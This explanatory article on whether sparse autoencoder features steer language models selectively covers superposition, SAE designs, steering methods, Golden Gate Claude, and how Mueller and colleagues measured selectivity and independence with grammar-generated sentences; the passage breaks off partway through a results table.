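# Why sparse autoencoder features may be neither selective nor independent when used to steer language models

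## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and why expect it to steer one concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features seem to represent one recognisable thing, such as a bridge, a bug in a piece of code, or the past tense. Researchers use features to study the internal activity of language models and to steer them, which means changing that activity while the model runs to shift its output towards a concept. A concept here is any property of text that a person can label without consulting the SAE, such as tense or sentiment. Researchers who steer with features hope that turning up one feature will change one concept and leave the others unchanged.

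### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. To do this, it represents each position as a vector (a long list of numbers) that each layer in turn reads and updates. These vectors are the model's activations. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and SAEs are usually attached there.

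Much research on the insides of language models starts from the guess that concepts are directions in this space of vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, spell the guess out: each thing the network represents has its own direction, and when several are present the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly it is present. (They use the word "feature" for whatever the network itself represents. An SAE feature is a different thing, so "concept" is the safer word for now.)

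A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, yet a model with a few thousand dimensions per layer seems to represent millions of concepts. Superposition is the hypothesis that the model stores the extra concepts in directions that overlap slightly. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this with five directions in a plane, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring concepts are both present at strength 1, projecting the sum of their directions back onto the first gives 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is the cosine of 72 degrees. It is interference from the second concept, and it does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

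Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that learned this arrangement. The networks had to compress five inputs into two numbers and then recover them. When all five inputs were usually present, the networks represented two of them as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each input was absent 80% of the time, the networks represented four inputs as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more directions than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

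Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to a real language model. One difficulty is that some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction, according to recent work cited in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

### What the SAE learns

If superposition is right, somebody who knew all the directions could often work out which few concepts are present in a given activation. Nobody does know them, since a trained model does not come with a list. An SAE has to learn the directions and the strengths together, from recorded activations alone. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a vector $f$ of feature activations, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

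$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $f$ is much longer than $x$, with one entry per feature. The entry $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, meaning how strongly it fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. So each feature has two parts, a detector in the encoder and a direction in the decoder. Training adjusts both to make this loss small:

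$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second punishes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep $f$ sparse:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the feature activations, which has the side effect of shrinking the activations that remain.
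- A Top-K SAE keeps the $k$ largest values, sets all others to zero, and needs no penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold, sets anything below it to zero, and penalises the number of features that still fire.

For example, the Top-K SAE in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) had 24,576 features, of which 32 could fire at a time.

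Because so few features can be active at once, the reconstruction is never perfect, and the part it misses can matter a great deal. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place of the real activations. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares the harm to the model's predictions with the harm from setting the activations to zero. But the predictions were still as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

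Levine raises the deeper question of whether an SAE recovers features that the network uses or imposes new coordinates that merely make the activations easier to describe. Some theorems guarantee a unique dictionary, up to relabelling and rescaling, but they assume that the features fire in well-spread combinations. Concepts in real text tend to occur together, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Two ways to steer

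One way to steer is to set a feature to a chosen value. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) encode the activation, overwrite one entry of $f$ with $\alpha$ times the feature's highest value on the training data, and decode the result. The steering coefficient $\alpha$ is 5 in their main experiments. O'Brien and colleagues do much the same but set the feature to a fixed number, such as 10 or 12. The other way is to skip the encoder and add a multiple of the decoder direction, $c\,d_i$, to the activation.

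When researchers set a feature, they usually also add back the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. Mueller and colleagues explain that without it, nobody could tell whether a change in the model's behaviour came from the steering or from what the SAE lost in reconstructing the activation. The loss is sometimes large. Their own Top-K SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, captured only about 78% of the variance in the activations when the training concepts were uncorrelated. But the steering formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) omits the error term. It raises the feature's value and decodes the result, so the model runs on the reconstruction plus the change from steering.

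Adding the error back also makes the two methods nearly the same thing. Set feature $i$ to the value $v$, decode, add the error, and almost everything cancels:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + (v - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Both methods push along the decoder direction. The only difference is that when one sets the feature's activation, the size of the push depends on how strongly the feature was already firing, whereas when one adds the direction, it does not.

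In a small example with invented numbers, activations have three dimensions, and a ReLU SAE with zero biases has two features. Feature 1 fires for the past tense and has the direction $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$. Feature 2 fires for positive sentiment and has the direction $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which overlaps with the first. The encoder computes $f_1 = x_1 - 0.75\,x_2$ and $f_2 = 1.25\,x_2$.

A sentence produces the activation $x = (2.6, 0.8, 0.3)$. The encoder gives $f_1 = 2$ and $f_2 = 1$. The decoder gives $2d_1 + d_2 = (2.6, 0.8, 0)$, so the reconstruction error is $(0, 0, 0.3)$. To steer towards positive sentiment, we set $f_2$ to 4. Decoding then gives $(4.4, 3.2, 0)$, and adding back the error gives $(4.4, 3.2, 0.3)$. Adding $3d_2$ to the original activation gives the same vector. The two methods would differ on a sentence where feature 2 was inactive, because setting $f_2$ to 4 would then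 add $4d_2$ instead of $3d_2$.

### Reading the effect

To find out what steering did, we need a way to read concepts from activations without using the SAE. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Levine compares probing and steering using the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". A probe for grammatical number predicts from the activation at the last word whether the subject is plural. A steering vector for the plural, added to the same activation, makes "are" more likely relative to "is". Deriving the probe from the steering vector, or the reverse, requires a further assumption about the geometry of the activation space.

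Logistic probes, a common kind, output log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the concept is present. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%. A rise of 2 takes a concept from 50% to 88%, or from 95% to 99.3%, so the same push can look large or small in percentages depending on where it starts. Mueller and colleagues measure steering in log-odds partly because effects are more likely to add up on that scale when probabilities are very high or very low. They steer most of their SAEs in the middle of the model but read the concepts with probes on its last layer, which better indica​te what the model is likely to write. These readings are still a classifier's estimates and don't involve counting anything in generated text.

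Back to the three-dimensional example. Suppose a sentiment probe reads the second number of the activation with a weight of 1, and a tense probe reads the first number with a weight of 1. The push raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2.4. It also raises the log-odds of the past tense by 1.8, although nobody touched the past-tense feature. Run the encoder again on the steered activation and it still gives $f_1 = 2$, exactly as before. In the SAE's coordinates the edit was clean. Whether it was clean for the model depends on how the later layers read the activation, and the SAE's equations contain nothing about later layers. (The overlap of 0.6 between the two directions is there to make the effect easy to see.)

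### From detecting a concept to steering it

A feature that fires on only one concept might be expected to steer only that concept. Suppose a feature fires only on past-tense sentences. The SAE then adds the feature's decoder direction to the reconstruction whenever the past tense is present, so that direction ought to be the model's own direction for the past tense. Elhage and colleagues point out that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept stored along a direction in a single step. Adding the direction by hand should therefore have the same effect as the past tense being present, and no other effect. Mueller and colleagues describe this as the implicit assumption in much of the field, and it often failed when they tested it with four known concepts.

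The first half of the argument has decent support. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on properties such as sentiment and the language of a text, and looked for the single SAE feature that best predicted the answer to each. The best features beat the best single entries of the raw residual stream, and they improved as the SAE trained, even though training never used the tasks' answers. Descriptions of what individual features represent are less reliable. Gao and colleagues recall a case in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an overly broad explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored highly.

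The argument is weaker for steering. The training loss rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations with few features, and no term in it depends on what the model then writes. A feature can therefore be an excellent detector even if adding its direction has several downstream effects, or very little effect. A second problem is steering strength. Superposition is tolerable because the interference between features is small, but steering harder increases that interference. If a feature's direction overlaps with another concept's direction by 0.05, then firing at its normal maximum of, say, 1 adds 0.05 along that other direction, and steering at five times the maximum adds 0.25. Training on ordinary text doesn't prepare the later layers for interference that large.

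### Golden Gate Claude

The most public attempt to steer a language model with a single feature came in May 2024. Researchers had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and for 24 hours anyone could chat with a version of the model in which they had turned that feature up. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to describe the bridge. Willison (2024), an outside user, reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked for pet pelican names and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

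The researchers had labelled the feature from the text and images that activate it, and turning it up made the model talk about the labelled subject in conversations that had nothing to do with bridges. This was evidence that, for at least one feature in a large commercial model, the concept that activates the feature is also the concept it steers the model toward.

Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". The change to the activations was precise, since it altered the value of one feature among millions, but the demonstration could not show whether the change in the model's behaviour was equally precise. Everyone who tried it was looking for the bridge, which was so prominent that they could easily have missed a drift towards cheerfulness, the past tense or worse arithmetic. Even the published examples are ambiguous. When the model describes itself as a bridge, the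 change in its self-description could count as part of the bridge concept or as damage to a different concept.

The demonstration also did not show that this was the only feature that could make the model mention the bridge. Features for San Francisco, fog or suspension bridges might have done so too, but nobody amplified them for comparison. It was also a single feature, chosen because it worked so well, so it is weak evidence of how a typical feature behaves. To find out which other concepts were affected, someone would have had to choose several in advance, score the replies for each with and without the feature amplified, and then repeat the test for other features.

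## How are selectivity and independence measured?

Mueller and colleagues ran the broader kind of test that Golden Gate Claude lacked. They found one feature for each concept on a list, steered those features one at a time, and recorded the effect on every concept. From these results, they calculated a selectivity score for each feature, which compares how much steering the feature affects its own concept with how much it affects the others. They also calculated an independence score for each concept, which compares how much steering its own feature affects it with how much steering other concepts' features affects it.

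Researchers also use other scores, some of which don't involve steering and some of which don't require a list of concepts. Much of the evidence about steering consists of disagreements between these scores, so their exact definitions matter.

### The steering matrix

Mueller and colleagues use sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They treat each of the 11 values as a separate concept and match it to the feature whose activation correlates best with it. They then steer each feature and record the change in the log-odds of all 11 values.

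The results form a square steering matrix $S$, with a row for each feature and a column for each concept value. The entry $S_{ij}$ is the change in the log-odds of concept $j$ from steering the feature for concept $i$, so the diagonal entries are the intended effects.

A perfect set of features would give large positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros almost everywhere else. The exceptions are other values of the same concept. Text that becomes more likely to be news has to become less likely to be something else, so negative numbers are correct there, and the formulas leave those entries out. If $O(i)$ is the set of values that belong to other concepts than $i$ does, then

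$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \in O(i)} |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j \in O(i)} |S_{ji}|}$$

The sum for selectivity runs along a row, and the sum for independence runs down a column. Here is an invented example with two unrelated concepts:

| | Change in concept A | Change in concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering feature A | 4 | 1 |
| Steering feature B | 3 | 3 |

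Feature A has a selectivity of 4/1 = 4, and feature B has a selectivity of 3/3 = 1. Concept A has an independence of 4/3 = 1.33, and concept B has an independence of 3/1 = 3. Feature A is therefore selective, but concept A is not independent, because steering feature B to change concept B also moves concept A by 3, nearly as much as feature A does. Concept B is more independent because feature A moves it by only 1, even though feature B is not selective. Anyone who wants to control both concepts needs both scores, but selectivity is enough for someone who plans to steer only feature A.

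### Reading a score

Each score is the intended effect divided by the sum of all the off-target effects, so it isn't a percentage and has no upper limit. The intended effect's share of the total is $s/(1+s)$ for a score of $s$, so a score of 4 means a share of 80%, a score of 1 means 50%, and a score of 0.25 means 20%.

The denominator is a sum, so a selectivity score falls as researchers test more concepts, even if the feature stays the same. Suppose a feature moves its target twice as far as it moves each other value. Its selectivity is 2 if researchers test one other value, 0.25 if they test eight, and 0.02 if they test a hundred. Scores from studies that test different lists of concepts are therefore not comparable.

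With Mueller and colleagues' 11 values, the sum has nine terms for a voice or a tense, eight for a sentiment and seven for a domain. If steering moved every value equally, the scores would be between 1/9 and 1/7, or 0.11 to 0.14. A sentiment feature that moved its target twice as far as each of the eight off-target values would score 2/8 = 0.25. These reference scores are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in the study. The average scores it reports, which range from 0.23 to 0.84, are hard to interpret without them.

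Several of the eight off-target values can also reflect the same side effect. Past and present are the only two tenses, so steering that raises the log-odds of the past by 1 lowers the log-odds of the present by 1, and the sum grows by 2. A shift in domain can enter the sum four times, so a sentiment feature whose only side effect is on domain can appear to have four side effects.

### What the two ratios miss

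Both formulas use absolute values, so a feature that lowers its own concept by 4 scores the same as one that raises it by 4. They also ignore the overall size of the effects. A feature that moves its target by 0.04 and everything else by 0.01 has a selectivity of 4, like feature A in the example, but it is too weak to be useful. Both problems are easy to see in the matrix, which Mueller and colleagues publish as a heatmap beside the scores.

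The entries in a row are also not on a common scale, because each concept has its own probe and one probe's log-odds may vary more widely than another's. If the tense probe had weights twice as large, every number in the tense columns would double, and the sentiment features would look less selective even though the model had not changed. This problem does not affect the measure of independence, because all the numbers in a column come from the same probe.

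But independence compares different features, so it depends on how hard the experimenter pushes each one. Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its own maximum, which may not push them all equally hard. If feature B in the example above were pushed half as hard, and its effects halved to 1.5 on each concept, the selectivities would still be 4 and 1. But the independence of concept A would double to 2.67, and that of concept B would drop from 3 to 1.5.

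Both scores also depend on which concepts and features are on the list. Selectivity doesn't count damage to anything off the list, so a feature could leave voice, tense and domain unchanged, make the model repeat itself endlessly, and still score very well. Independence covers only the 11 chosen features, but an SAE has thousands more, and any of them might also change the concept. For example, if two features both control the past tense, only the better correlated one has a row in the matrix. Adding concepts or features to the list can lower a score but never raise it, so in this respect both scores are upper bounds.

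Finally, the measurements depend on the accuracy of the probes. Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others, so the off-target effects are unlikely to come from, say, a tense probe that partly detects sentiment. But accuracy on ordinary sentences is weaker evidence that the probes are accurate on activations that steering has pushed far outside their usual range.

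### Disjointness

Selectivity and independence come from steering one feature at a time. Disjointness is about steering two at once. Write $\Delta_k(i)$ for the change in the log-odds of concept $k$ from steering feature $i$ alone, and $\Delta_k(i,j)$ for the change from steering features $i$ and $j$ in the same run. The two features are disjoint if

$$\Delta_k(i,j) = \Delta_k(i) + \Delta_k(j)$$

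To test this, Mueller and colleagues steer the two features in separate runs, add the effects, and compare the sum with the effect of steering both at once. In the example, the features are disjoint if steering both moves concept A by 4 + 3 = 7 and concept B by 1 + 3 = 4, though feature B would still be unselective. Conversely, two features could each move only their own concept when steered alone but weaken each other when steered together.

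Disjointness is useful because it makes steering predictable. Someone who has measured each feature separately can work out what any pair will do, including the side effects. But disjointness is not evidence that steering is free of side effects. A feature that never has any effect also passes the test, since it is disjoint from every other feature.

The idea comes from genetics, where Xu, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Pairwise Interactions from Unstructured Data*, looked for pairs of genes that interact. The classic case is synthetic lethality, in which a cell survives the loss of either of two genes but dies if it loses both, so experiments on single genes can't reveal the connection. Xu and colleagues test for the absence of interaction in two ways, calling two perturbations "disjoint" if the changes in probability add up and "separable" if the changes in log-probability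 do. Mueller and colleagues adopted the term "disjoint", but their formula adds logarithms, so it is closer in form to the separability test.

Whether two features appear to interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a concept has a probability of 10%, one feature raises it to 20%, and another raises it to 30%. If changes in probability add up, steering with both gives 40%. If changes in log-odds add up, it gives 49%. If changes in log-probability add up, it gives 60%. A pair that shows no interaction on one of these scales therefore shows some on the other two. Xu and colleagues make the same point with cells in a dish, where the correct formula for "no interaction" depends on whether one counts the surviving cells or the dead ones.

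### Scores that involve no steering

Correlational metrics use only feature activations and concept labels. They come from older research on training networks so that each unit captures one of the factors behind the data. Mueller and colleagues use five of these metrics.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average correlation between each concept and its best single feature, measured on separate test sentences. The best feature is the one whose activation correlates most strongly with the concept on the training data. An MCC of 1 means that every concept has a feature that tracks it perfectly, apart from scale. A middling MCC doesn't show that the features are selective, because a feature that correlates at 0.7 with the past tense can also correlate at 0.7 with positive sentiment, even if the two concepts are unrelated.

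The other four come from a framework that Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, extended. For disentanglement and completeness, train a classifier to predict each concept from all the features, and note how much each feature contributes. Let $R_{ij}$ be the contribution of feature $i$ to predicting concept $j$, scaled so that the contributions to each concept sum to 1. Let $P_{ij}$ be the same numbers rescaled so that each feature's row sums to 1. With $K$ concepts and $L$ features,

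$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i} R_{ij} \log_L R_{ij}$$

Disentanglement, $D_i$, is 1 if feature $i$ helps to predict only one concept and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Completeness, $C_j$, is 1 if only one feature helps to predict concept $j$ and 0 if all features help equally. The overall scores are averages, with the disentanglement average weighted towards features that contribute more.

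In an example with four features and two concepts, features 1 and 2 contribute equally to predicting the past tense, feature 3 alone predicts positive sentiment, and feature 4 predicts neither. Disentanglement is 1, the maximum, because no feature helps predict both concepts. Completeness is 1 for positive sentiment but 0.5 for the past tense, which is spread over two features. Spreading one concept over several features is called feature splitting, and low completeness is usually a sign of it. The score also depends on the dictionary size, $L$, because $L$ is the base of the logarithm. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, a concept spread evenly over ten features still scores 0.76, and one spread evenly over 128 scores 0.5.

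Informativeness is how accurately a classifier can predict the concept when it may use all the features. Explicitness is whether a simple classifier is enough to reach that accuracy. To compute it, Eastwood and colleagues train classifiers of increasing capacity and plot their error against capacity. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest classifier reaches the lowest error, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from a baseline to the lowest error as capacity grows.

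An extreme case shows why all four measures are needed. Eastwood and colleagues consider a representation in which every unit is a different blend of all the factors. A linear classifier can recover the factors, so informativeness and explicitness are both 1. But disentanglement and completeness are both 0, because no unit represents any particular factor.

### What these scores would predict about steering

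If a feature's activations were a reliable guide to its effects, each metric would imply something about steering:

- A high MCC would mean that every concept has a feature worth trying.
- High disentanglement would mean that steering this feature leaves other concepts alone. Mueller and colleagues expected high disentanglement to bring both high selectivity and high independence.
- Low completeness would mean that a single feature controls only part of its concept. They therefore expected that where steering failed, it would fail by moving the target too little, and not by moving other things.
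- High informativeness and explicitness would promise very little. They show that the information is somewhere in the features and easy to read, but the single feature that an experimenter picks may still be a blend of several concepts.

If disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness were all 1, each concept would have its own feature. Mueller and colleagues argue that one could then predict the effects of steering by linear extrapolation, even when steering several features at once.

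### Where the correlational metrics go wrong

These metrics can be misleading even about the properties they are meant to measure. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial representations of known quality. When the underlying factors were strongly correlated, the MCC approached 1 even for a representation that mixed them all together. This problem doesn't affect the steering study by Mueller and colleagues, which shares three authors with that paper, because the concepts in its test sentences are uncorrelated.

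The MCC can also be high for pure noise, since the best of many random features will match any label fairly well by luck. In one test, random codes scored 0.83 when there were half as many codes as samples, and Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting the MCC once the ratio of codes to samples passes about 0.1. The ratio alone can't determine the score, though. Their own approximation for the score of random codes is $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$, for $m$ codes and $n$ samples, which gives only about 0.14 for 10,000 random features and 1,000 sentences, although the ratio is 10. The inflation comes from choosing the best match and scoring it on the same data, whereas Mueller and colleagues choose it on one set of sentences and score it on another.

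Two other failures are harder to dismiss for SAEs, which have far more features than there are labelled concepts. The MCC falls when a factor is spread over several codes, even if no information is lost. In the tests it fell from about 0.85 with twice as many codes as factors to about 0.65 with ten times as many. Disentanglement has the opposite problem, because it can rise as codes are added even when the representation mixes its factors. Joshi and colleagues saw it rise from about 0.42 to about 0.80 for such a representation as the number of codes grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. An SAE with thousands of features and 11 concept values has a far higher ratio than that. High disentanglement in an SAE is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and it is less surprising if such features steer badly.

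Disentanglement and completeness also depend on how one measures a feature's contribution. When Eastwood and colleagues scored the raw pixels of robot-arm images, disentanglement was 0.22 using a neural network for the predictions and 0.84 using a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. Explicitness depends on the type of classifier too.

Better versions of these metrics would still be limited because they use only the SAE's encoder. Replacing every decoder direction with a random vector would leave all five scores unchanged, but it would ruin steering, which adds the decoder direction.

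### Removing features instead of amplifying them

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a score called Targeted Probe Perturbation that involves intervening on the model's activations. It uses texts sorted into classes, such as professions, and trains a probe for each class. For each probe, it sets the features that matter most to that probe to zero and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. Ideally, only the targeted probe becomes less accurate. The score is the difference between the targeted probe's drop in accuracy and that of the other probes.

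This score resembles selectivity, but zeroing a feature shows whether the probe relied on it and reveals little about what happens when the feature is five times stronger than normal. The classes also belong to one category, so the score compares one profession with another. The ratios of Mueller and colleagues leave out these pairs.

The score is also unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 50 features removed at a time, it averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, too much variation to detect small differences between SAEs. With 500 removed, it was steadier but got worse as an SAE trained. A score from another test, RAVEL, was much more repeatable, at 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001. RAVEL tests whether editing features can change what a model predicts about one entity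 without affecting related entities. Chanin could not check it against a known right answer because it needs a real language model, whose true features nobody knows. The audit did not cover selectivity or independence, but a ratio with a small denominator may well be noisy in the same way.

### Measuring side effects without concept labels

All the scores so far need someone to choose and label concepts. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, avoids this with two measures that apply to any feature. For both, Duan adds the feature's decoder direction, usually at strength 1, at the last token of each text in a varied set. Some texts activate the feature strongly, some hardly or not at all, and some are random. For each text, Duan records the changes in the model's logits (its raw scores for every possible next token) and in the features of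 a second SAE at a later layer.

Collateral spread is the number of later features that steering changes per unit of effect on the logits. Duan takes a fixed panel of later features that are often active, counts those whose activation changes by more than 0.05, and divides the average count by the average length of the change in the logits. If steering changes 12 of these features on average and the change in the logits has an average length of 4, the collateral spread is 3. Dividing by the effect keeps a feature from appearing selective merely because it is weak.

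Stability is whether the effect points the same way in different texts. If $\Delta\ell_t$ is the change in the logits on text $t$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over all $n$ texts, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t} \cos\!\left(\Delta\ell_t,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)$$

A feature's stability is 1 if steering with it always changes the logits in the same direction. Duan also uses absolute stability, which takes the absolute value of each cosine, so reversals don't lower it. If a feature has a certain effect on three texts and exactly the opposite effect on a fourth, its stability is 0.5, but its absolute stability is 1. A steering matrix can hide such reversals because it summarises the effects on all the sentences in one number for each feature and concept.

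Because collateral spread doesn't use labels, it cannot separate side effects from the intended effect. Turning up a bridge feature should move later features for bridges, but each of those adds as much to the count as a feature for arithmetic would. The count also depends on how well the later SAE divides concepts into features, and it treats a later feature that moves by 0.06 the same as one that moves by 6.

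Collateral spread is also hard to compare across models and steering strengths. At the same strength, the groups of features that Duan compared moved 12 to 15 later features on average in GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, and about 15 in Gemma-2-2B. The logits changed about ten times as much in Gemma, so collateral spread was 3.5 to 4 in GPT-2-small and about 0.4 in Gemma. Because the gap comes mainly from the logits, it doesn't show that Gemma's features are nine times cleaner. The score also depends on strength within a single model. For one group of features in GPT-2-small, it rose from 0.76 to 1.71 when Duan doubled the strength from 0.5 to 1.

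Stability also has a limitation, because it compares effects token by token. A feature that reliably produced the past tense would make "walked" more likely in one sentence and "ate" in another. These are different changes to the logits, so the feature's stability could be low even though its effect on tense was consistent. A feature that made the same irrelevant word more likely everywhere would have a stability close to 1.

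## What happens when four known concepts are steered one at a time?

To fill in a steering matrix, researchers need sentences whose concepts they know. Ordinary text has no such labels, so Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar. The SAEs they trained on these sentences did well on most of the correlational metrics, but steering with the features usually changed many concepts at once.

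### Sentences from a grammar

The grammar is a list of rules for building sentences, with some randomness in which rule applies. One rule builds a passive sentence in the present tense from an object, "is", a participle, "by" and a subject. Other rules fill those slots according to domain and sentiment. The subject of a negative fantasy sentence might be "the evil sorcerer", and the subject of a positive news sentence might be "the successful team". "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is an active, present-tense, positive sentence about science. Because the rules determine each sentence's labels, nobody has to annotate the sentences afterwards.

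The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. By default, the values of each concept are about equally common, and knowing the value of one concept in a sentence doesn't help predict the others. These conditions are more favourable for an SAE than those in real text.

To make the task harder, Mueller and colleagues also trained SAEs on sets in which science and positive sentiment were correlated. They set the correlation anywhere from 0.1 to 1 by including more sentences that have both. At 0.9, most science sentences are positive and most positive sentences are about science. At 1, neither concept occurs without the other, so no method can separate them without further assumptions. The two concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences, so an SAE that had merged them during training would do worse on the test.

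### The models and the SAEs

The experiments used two models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, a much smaller open research model. Besides ReLU and Top-K SAEs, Mueller and colleagues trained two less common kinds. In a SpADE SAE, a feature fires when the activation is close to a point learned for that feature, which allows for concepts with irregular shapes. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences, so its features represent changes, such as from negative to positive. For comparison, they included SAEs that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, and probes trained on the concept labels.

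These SAEs differ greatly in sparsity. The table shows the average share of inactive features for SAEs trained at a correlation of 0.1 and for those trained on ordinary text.

| SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 54.6% | 49.6% |
| Top-K | 97.6% | 99.4% |
| SpADE | 58.8% | 96.8% |
| SSAE | 99.1% | 91.5% |
| Trained on ordinary text | 99.8% | 99.6% |

About half of the features in the ReLU SAEs are active at once, compared with fewer than one in 200 in the SAEs trained on ordinary text. The ReLU SAEs' steering results are therefore weak evidence about the SAEs people use in practice. The Top-K SAEs are a closer match, though the one for Gemma-2-2B reconstructs the activations poorly.

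### What the features detect

The probes tracked the concepts best, as expected of classifiers trained on the labels. Their mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was well above that of every SAE until the training correlation reached 0.9. SSAEs and Top-K SAEs came next. The SAEs trained on ordinary text did about as well as these two. Mueller and colleagues had expected them to do worse, reasoning that an SAE would find the four concepts more easily in text where little else varies.

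Correlation in the training data lowered MCC less than might be expected. For the probes and the SpADE SAEs, MCC was steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. For the SSAEs, it was steady up to a correlation of 1.

The other four metrics explain why the SAEs' MCC was far from perfect. Every kind of SAE scored high on disentanglement, which means that most features helped to predict only one concept. Informativeness and explicitness were also high, as a simple classifier could predict every concept almost perfectly from the full set of features. But completeness was low, because each concept was spread over many features. The model's raw activations scored lower on the first three metrics, so the SAEs had apparently made the concepts easier to tell apart. Some of that advantage may come simply from having more features, as in the tests by Joshi and colleagues.

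To measure how widely each concept was spread across features, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of features, then raised the limit. For most of the SAEs, the probes improved little beyond about ten features, but for the ReLU SAEs they had not levelled off between 10 and 50. This is a lot of features for concepts as simple as tense and sentiment, and it suggests that steering with a single feature uses only part of what the SAE has learned about the concept.

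If these metrics predicted the effects of steering well, steering the single best feature for a concept might change that concept only weakly, but it should not change the other concepts.

### What steering one feature changes

When Mueller and colleagues steered the best feature for each of the 11 concept values, the intended value usually became more likely. The other values of the same concept became less likely, as they should. But with every kind of SAE, steering also affected many unrelated concepts.

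In the July 2026 version of the study by Mueller and colleagues, the ReLU SAE for Pythia-70M had a mean selectivity of 0.29 and a mean independence of 0.32. The Top-K SAE for the same model did much better, at 0.84 and 0.60.

The 11 features have an average of eight off-target values each, so the ReLU SAE's selectivity of 0.29 means that steering moved the target roughly 2.3 times as far as it moved a typical off-target value (0.29 × 8). The Top-K SAE's selectivity of 0.84 means 6.7 times as far. The intended effect was therefore usually the largest one, particularly with the Top-K SAE, but the off-target effects together were still larger. The intended effect made up about 22% of the total movement for the ReLU SAE and 46% for the Top-K SAE.

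In the first version of the study, from December 2025, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature for each concept that had the largest estimated influence on a probe at the last layer, rather than the one that correlated best with the concept. The table shows the mean scores from that version, with the score of the best feature or concept in brackets.

| Model and SAE | Training correlation | Selectivity: mean (best) | Independence: mean (best) |
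|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.31 (0.48) |
| | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.50) |
| Pythia-70M, Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.76) |
| | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.36 (1.00) |
| Pythia-70M, SSAE | 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.28 (0.76) |
| | 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.42 (1.41) |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 0.1 | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.21 (0.47) |
| | 0.9 | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Gemma-2-2B, Top-K | 0.1 | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.21 (0.75) |
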